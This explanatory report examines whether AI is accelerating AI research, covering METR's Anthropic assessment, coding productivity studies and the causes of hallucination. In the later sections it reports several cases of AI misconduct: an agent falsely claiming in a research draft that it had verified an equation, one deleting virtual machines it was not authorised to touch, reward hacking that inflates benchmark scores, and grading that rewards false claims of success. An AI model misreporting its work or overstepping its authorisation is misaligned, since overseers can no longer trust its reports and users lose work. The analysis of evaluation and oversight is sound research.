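However, people also reviewed code less closely. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from 19% to 84% of pull requests. A fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a reversal, so the flat reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality than it would have been under the old review process. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

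The company also suited AI unusually well, with no limit on how much developers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. AI companies offer similar conditions, so the study may apply better to them than to most employers.

There are signs that AI developers, too, review code less often when AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

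### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

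| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think human work later in the process limits the gain, because someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. With that value and equal weights, the formula used earlier for labour and computing implies that doubling the code would raise output by 21% if human effort stayed the same, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

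Some of the code is also not good enough to use. METR's *Notes* report that, in one test, project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. A developer who counts code as finished once it passes the tests will therefore overestimate how much AI has contributed.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them.

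These results don't transfer directly to AI companies. A research team rarely needs to release an app, and its code is useful once an experiment has run, so the stages that slow down ordinary software development may matter less. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code in an AI laboratory. Still, it shows that the number of lines written can be a poor measure of the finished product.

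### From a fast task to a slightly faster project

AI can speed up a task much more than the whole project, even when both speed-ups are measured accurately. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 16 of them writing code and 24 planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI makes writing code eight times as fast, so it takes 2 hours instead of 16, but checking and repairing the code takes another 4. The week's work now takes 30 hours.

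Suppose also that the researcher's project lasts 26 weeks. The researcher spends half of that time working and the other half waiting for training runs, which AI does not shorten.

| Speed-up | With 4 hours of checking | If the code needed no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 8 |
| Writing and checking code | 2.7 | 8 |
| The researcher's whole week | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| The whole project | 1.14 | 1.21 |

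In this example, an eightfold gain on coding shortens the project by only about three weeks. Checking for false output uses up most of the gain on the task, as the checking-time bound implies, but perfect code would save the project little more than one further week. False output would delay the project more if a wrong result meant repeating a long training run.

The example assumes that the researcher does the same work as before. In practice, people do more of a task when it takes less time, and the extra code may be worth something. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more research Anthropic's staff would produce if they really write eight times as much code. If coding took half of their time before AI and everything else stays the same, a standard economic formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times as much research. The result depends little on how well extra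 code can substitute for other work, staying between 2.6 and 3.1 for elasticities of substitution from 0.3 to 3.

Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI seemed to write about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, though that figure is very uncertain. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, and helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Staff may also write code that adds almost nothing, and Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

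The GitHub data are a reason for more caution. Lines of code rose 17-fold there, so the square-root rule would predict about four times as much output per person, whereas releases rose by 30%. Releases are a narrow measure of what a programmer produces, but the difference is large.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess of about 1.55 times for Anthropic's staff. It counts a gain as four times only if AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. People who say their current tasks would take four times as long without AI are describing a much smaller benefit, because they would not have chosen all of those tasks without it.

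Redwood Research also estimates how much such gains speed up AI progress. It raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55 to allow for limited computing power. It then applies the result to only two-thirds of AI progress, because it assumes the remaining third comes from larger training runs. The table shows the results for three estimates of the gain per person.

| Estimate | Output per person | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
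|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Median in Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The power of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, even a true fourfold gain per person could mean that AI progresses anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

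## Whether AI is improving faster because AI helps build it

Redwood Research's estimates of the pace of AI progress start from how much more people seem to get done, then apply several rough corrections. A company can measure the pace more directly by testing each new model and recording how quickly the scores rise. This is also a better test of how much hallucination matters, because a false result doesn't improve the finished model.

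The false 84% from the overnight experiment would count towards most measures of activity. The agent wrote code, completed a run and produced a report, and the researcher might say in a survey that it had saved a day's work. But a useless change to the training recipe wouldn't improve the next model. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes a year without AI and finds 50 real improvements. With AI, it tests 4,000 and reports 200 improvements, of which 100 are false. It runs four times as many experiments, but its models improve only about twice as fast. The models' scores also reflect the time staff spend checking false results, which they could have spent on real ones.

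If AI has doubled the pace at which finished models improve, that doubling already includes the effects of wasted experiments, time spent checking and errors nobody caught, so false output can't have cancelled the gain.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers working inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

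The team measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
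| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the 1.4 figure is a good reason not to treat the doubling as established.

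METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This figure is much less certain than the index estimate, and the public can't examine the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

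Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. The assessment is still more independent than anything else available on progress inside an AI company, but anyone who accepts the 80% has to rely on METR's judgement.

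### A faster pace or a single jump

To estimate a change of pace, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one straight line to the models before a chosen break and another to the models after it, and divides the second slope by the first. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the later trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year. At a ratio of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year. The ratio depends on choices such as where to put the break and which models to count, so analyses of the same company can produce very different answers.

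Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be the cause. It fitted several candidate curves to the scores and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This test was needed because two lines always fit a set of scores at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't prove that the pace changed.

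A single large gain can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a company finishes thirteen models a month apart, and each scores 1.25 points more than the last, or 15 points a year. The seventh also brings a one-off gain of 8 points, perhaps because it is much bigger. A straight line fitted to all thirteen scores rises by 26 points a year, about 1.7 times the pace before and after the jump.

Anthropic's public models are consistent with a one-time jump, because Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. After a one-time jump, later models would have returned to the old rate of improvement, but they kept improving faster. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

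The truth may be a mixture of a one-time jump and a faster trend. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but a forecast that extends a slope of 1.9 would count the one-time gain as if it happened every year. Some of the unreleased models also seem to be versions of models that Anthropic did release, so they add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

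### What the extra computing did

Anthropic trains each generation of models with more compute than the last, and this alone makes the models better. But compute could explain a change of pace only if it grew faster than before, because steady growth also contributed to the earlier trend. If training compute used to grow fourfold a year and supplied half of all progress, its contribution would have to triple to double the overall pace on its own. That would require compute to grow 64-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4). METR had Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

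However, Anthropic may also have increased its supply of computing for experiments, because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument uses the same exponent for labour that Redwood Research used:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

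If labour and experiment computing both double, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave about 44% for AI. This is only a rough illustration because Anthropic does not publish how much computing it uses for experiments. Some of the contribution from extra computing could arguably be credited to AI too, since that computing would have been less useful without AI to design and run the experiments.

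Predictions about future progress depend on how much of the speed-up came from extra research labour and how much from extra computing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already gained about a twofold speed-up from more research labour without running short of computing. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of computing would stop almost any speed-up, but not the milder view that a shortage will become a problem later. If Tadepalli is right, however, computing grew along with labour, so the speed-up does not rule out the first view. An acceleration that needs more computing at every step is also not self-sustaining in the sense defined earlier.

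METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material, so outsiders can't tell how it accounted for the computing power needed to run experiments.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The timing makes it unlikely that AI assistance caused the whole acceleration. The faster trend begins in October 2025, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a useful model affects later ones. Any AI tools that contributed would therefore date from mid-2025 or earlier, and METR's trials from that year found that AI either slowed programmers down or sped them up modestly. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration. Its 80% figure refers to why progress is still fast now.

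The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI, rather than because of coding agents. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why the second speed-up should have a different cause from the first.

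This explanation fits the size of the change well but the timing less well, since Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, eight months before the break. It also doesn't address the evidence that METR saw and could not publish. A new training method should change the slope once, whereas a feedback loop should make the line keep getting steeper. One year of data is not enough to show which is happening.

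The table shows what different answers would mean for AI's contribution. The third column assumes that if, say, 80% of the acceleration came from AI, the pace would have risen only 20% as much without it. The last column uses Redwood Research's formula in reverse to find the gain in research labour that would produce this effect.

| Acceleration | AI's share of it | Effect of AI on the pace | Gain in labour needed |
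|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 1.9 | 44% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.4 | 44% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |

These gains in labour are close to the 1.55 and 2.5 times that Redwood Research and Kwa estimated by a different method. The estimates agree only loosely, but the agreement makes it less likely that the productivity figures merely reflect staff mistaking activity for progress.

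Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, arrives at a much larger figure of perhaps ten times. If AI caused the whole doubling, algorithmic improvements must be arriving two to three times as fast, since they are only one source of progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment computing matter equally, so labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the gain from the company's internal models at about 12 times, compared with a median of four in the March poll. Cotra finds the match with the tenfold estimate encouraging, but that estimate depends on AI having caused nearly all of the acceleration, and METR's trials are a reason to distrust the staff reports.

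### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic gave a more cautious account in August, in a public risk report covering February to July 2026. It wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

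"Less than two" is consistent with "1.97" but leaves a very different impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

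A twofold speedup is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under the version in force since July, the company has reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Shortly before METR's report was published, Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer estimates just below two, but if it wants to impress investors, it may also have a reason to prefer higher ones.

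In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder for AI than the work it has already taken on.

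The 26% is a share of the work, so it can't be compared directly with the acceleration in capability. If people did as much as they would have done without AI and Claude added the rest, total work would be 1.35 times as large (100 ÷ 74). To reach the gains of two to three times in the table, Claude would also have to make people considerably faster at the 74% they lead. Unlike a capability score, the share also doesn't fall if some of the work is worthless, because a project led by an agent still counts if the agent reports a false result.

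In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Whether a system meets the first goal depends heavily on what counts as an intern, since human interns contribute useful results even though others check their work. OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents finish without intervention are more specific, but like Anthropic's 26%, they describe how the company does its research, not how much faster its models improve.

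OpenAI has also credited GPT-5.6 Sol with launching and monitoring a training process that made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. A company can confirm such a gain by timing the system before and after, so it is good evidence of useful work. But it is one improvement among many, and OpenAI has not published an outside assessment, like METR's, of the overall pace.

### Whether discoveries have sped up in public

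If AI is speeding up research, discoveries outside AI companies might also be arriving faster. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), written for METR, Cunningham and Rush use public records to compare the pace of discovery in 2026 with earlier years in computer security, mathematics and optimisation.

The clearest rise was in security. The table counts newly disclosed flaws in widely used software.

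| Software | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Records confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Hallucination affects these counts less than it would affect raw reports, because someone normally verifies that a flaw exists before it is listed. The counts still overstate the practical change, because the more severe categories grew less and the number of flaws known to be exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all disclosed flaws.

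Cunningham and Rush found some acceleration in mathematics but considered it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on a public archive roughly doubled between January and July, but the increase doesn't show how many are important or correct. In 2026, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists of open problems, but that count is now out of date. In December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

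Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimisation, the area closest to AI research. The most relevant series is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. AI had contributed five of its improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual pace, and no gain in its playing strength came from a language model.

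One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since changed abruptly. It describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Researchers had lowered the best known value only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in the years after 2010, but in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found method that lowered it to 2.25. This shows how quickly a flat record can go out of date, although the result is purely theoretical and doesn't make today's training runs any cheaper.

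Hallucination is a poor explanation for why the other six have not accelerated. Anyone can rerun a nanoGPT record and time it, so false claims are easy to reject. In a similar contest to train an image-recognition system, an AI engine cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. The organisers had not accepted a later claim of 1.83 seconds, which came with warnings that the system might have gamed the rules. These contests have not sped up as much as the search for security flaws, so easy checking does not seem to be enough for AI to speed up a field.

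Cunningham and Rush suggest several other explanations. People may have spent much more on AI for finding security flaws than on AI for improving chess programs. Language models may also be worse at optimisation, or AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy could explain why the public record is flat despite METR's findings at Anthropic. But it could also explain almost any lack of public evidence, so it deserves only modest weight.

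The improvements companies have disclosed are mostly small. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important operation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the field triples its training efficiency in a year, which would take about 110 savings of that size. Companies may find that many, but a few well-publicised examples aren't enough to show that they do.

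### Where benchmark scores can mislead

False research results inflate capability scores less easily than they inflate code counts, but some do raise them. A fabricated accuracy figure doesn't improve the next model, but reward hacking can raise its score. If an agent proposes training data that closely resemble a benchmark's questions, the model's score rises more than its ability, and the company records the false improvement as progress. Test questions that accidentally leak into an experiment's training data could have the same effect.

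Over-fitting could explain the acceleration only if it had become worse. If every model scored 10 points too high, the slope would be unchanged. To turn a true pace of 15 points a year into an apparent 29, the inflation would have to grow by 14 points every year. That seems a lot for a company whose models METR thinks may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. nostalgebraist also notes that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, not just in the version that Anthropic runs itself. Over-fitting could still account for part of the rise, particularly if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

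According to METR, Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Once most models get nearly everything right, a large gain in ability may produce only a small gain in score. This could hide some of the acceleration or make the estimate depend heavily on the few tests that remain hard. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

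A more serious limit is that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. The gap can be large even in programming, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed one benchmark's tests. AI may also speed up progress more on well-specified tasks than on others, because researchers can quickly check whether a change improved a score. Where no clear score exists, a false result can go unnoticed for longer, and the index doesn't measure models' progress on such work. So the index fully reflects any slowdown from hallucination in the abilities it measures, but the slowdown could be much greater for research judgement or the design of new experiments.

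Scores also don't reflect damage that has not yet appeared. A hidden fault in a company's research code might not affect this year's models but still waste months of work on next year's. Staff who skip checks to meet a deadline would make current progress look faster but slow later progress.

The pace also doesn't show how much faster progress would be without false results. In the example of 4,000 experiments, the company's models improved twice as fast even though half of its apparent discoveries were false. A company that ran 2,000 experiments and reported no false successes could see the same doubling. More reliable agents could help the first company a great deal, while the second would need more ideas or more computing power. METR's figure of 1.9 fits both cases equally well, so we need evidence on the errors to tell which is closer to the truth.

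## Why models hallucinate, and whether better models do it less

How much hallucination will slow research depends on what causes it and whether those causes weaken as models improve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements arise from ordinary statistical errors in the first stage of training, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

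"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why generating true statements is harder than recognising them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign each piece of text a probability that matches how often it occurs. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof uses the model as a true-or-false classifier.

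Suppose that half of a set of statements are true ones from the training data and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Both kinds of mistake the classifier can make lead to false output:

- If it labels 10% of the falsehoods true, each of these has a probability above the cut-off. Together they must make up at least 10% of what the model generates.
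- If it labels true statements false, and these make up 10% of real text, the model must still put about 10% of its output below the cut-off to match real text. There are too few true statements to fill that 10% at such low probabilities, so falsehoods fill most of it.

In this example the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, but about 20% of the generated text is false. The general result is:

false output ≥ 2 × classification error − (true statements ÷ false statements) − calibration error

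The first correction is small for birthdays because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Calibration error is the difference between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep this error small, because if it were large, the model could fit the data better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

The proof applies to any model that fits its training text well, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and outputs "I don't know" when it finds none never hallucinates. It avoids errors because it doesn't match the full range of human text, which also makes it of little use for research.

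### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from a modest number of examples because spelling has patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

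This follows from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further examples will probably concern people who don't appear in the sample at all. The model has no information about those people, but it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces one. It may well have memorised some of the facts it saw once, but the number of such facts can be used to estimate how many similar facts it never saw.

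Much of the detail in AI research is like an obscure person's birthday, in that an agent can't work it out from other things it has learned. A baseline's exact score may appear in only one paper, and the result of last night's run isn't in any training data. The agent has to read such figures from a file.

Other errors come from weaknesses in the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data and make more errors on questions unlike any in that data.

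Research raises a further difficulty because a discovery is also a statement that isn't in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, doesn't define truth beyond the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theory separates true statements from false ones, but a model can't tell a new truth from a new falsehood using the training text alone. It needs a proof, an experiment or some other check.

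### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training could teach a model to output "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. At 75% confidence, answering gains 0.75 points on average and loses 0.25 × 3, also 0.75, so answering is no better than abstaining. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6.

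| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A test must deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer if a model is to answer only when its confidence is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state this threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They also want this change in the main tests of ability, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

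Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets five of them right. Ordinary grading ranks the guesser higher, 75 to 70, despite its 25 false answers. With the three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser scores zero and the model that abstained still scores 70.

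Training that rewards only correct answers directly creates the same incentive to guess. Web search helps, but when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty. This argument explains why hallucination persists, but Kalai and colleagues did not test how much different scoring would reduce it.

### How a model recognises what it has learned

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that the numbers a model computes internally while processing text carry signals about whether its answer is accurate.

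In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism behind hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal features, patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that push the model towards declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the "known entity" features. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model stated that Batkin played chess.

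The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall a correct title. False citations in research could arise in the same way, since models recognise the best-known authors and methods most strongly. But this work covered only one small, now old model, and the tracing methods explain only part of what happens inside it.

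### What long agent runs add

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a run lasting several days may produce far more. The scaffold therefore has to replace old material with a summary, and later summarize that summary. If each round keeps 95% of the caveats, about 60% remain after ten rounds. A note that an older model scored 84% on last year's test may be shortened to "84%", which the agent then credits to the wrong run. This is one likely source of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

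Models can also lose track of instructions. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer them as a new goal and lost sight of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI says Astra handles these messages better.

An agent's final report may also read as though a step succeeded when a search returned nothing or a program crashed. In one incident from OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model changed an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither, and its reasoning showed that it had the correct information. When the user challenged the claim, the model found that its script had assigned the expected answer. In another incident, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

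The scoring argument helps explain such reports. Suppose a task is impossible, and a grader that sees only the final report awards one point for success and nothing for an admission of failure. If a false claim of success gets past the grader one time in five, it earns 0.2 points on average. Admitting failure scores better only if the grader deducts more than a quarter of a point for each false claim it catches. Training with a weak grader could therefore teach a model to report success whether or not it has succeeded.

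OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related explanation for misaligned behaviour in coding, attributing it mainly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and an overly permissive reading of the user's instructions. More knowledge alone would not remove either cause. Small errors also multiply over a long chain of steps.

### Whether factual recall is improving

In April 2025, hallucination seemed to be getting worse. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, an internal test about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. The older o1 had hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both correct and false.

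The rise did not last. Without web access, the average hallucination rate was 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to OpenAI figures quoted in stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025). These figures come from a different test than o3's 33%, so they aren't directly comparable with it. With web access, the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

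OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. This probably favours the newer model, because questions that older models got wrong will make those models look worse than random questions would. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

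Independent results show a clearer improvement. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, criticises tests that reward guessing. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

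GPT-5.5 later led on accuracy in Artificial Analysis' results, and Claude Fable 5.1 then took first place. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers in the table is accuracy minus the net score. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

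| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, from 37% with GPT-5.5 to 12% with Fable 5.2. The true improvement is probably larger, because the current version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most of the gain came from greater knowledge, which alone would have cut wrong answers to 18% if Fable 5.2 had kept GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate. The rest came from declining to answer more often when it didn't know. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

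Models that recall more facts do not always hallucinate less. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding hallucination. In the current version of the ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%, so a low rate may show only that a model often declines to answer.

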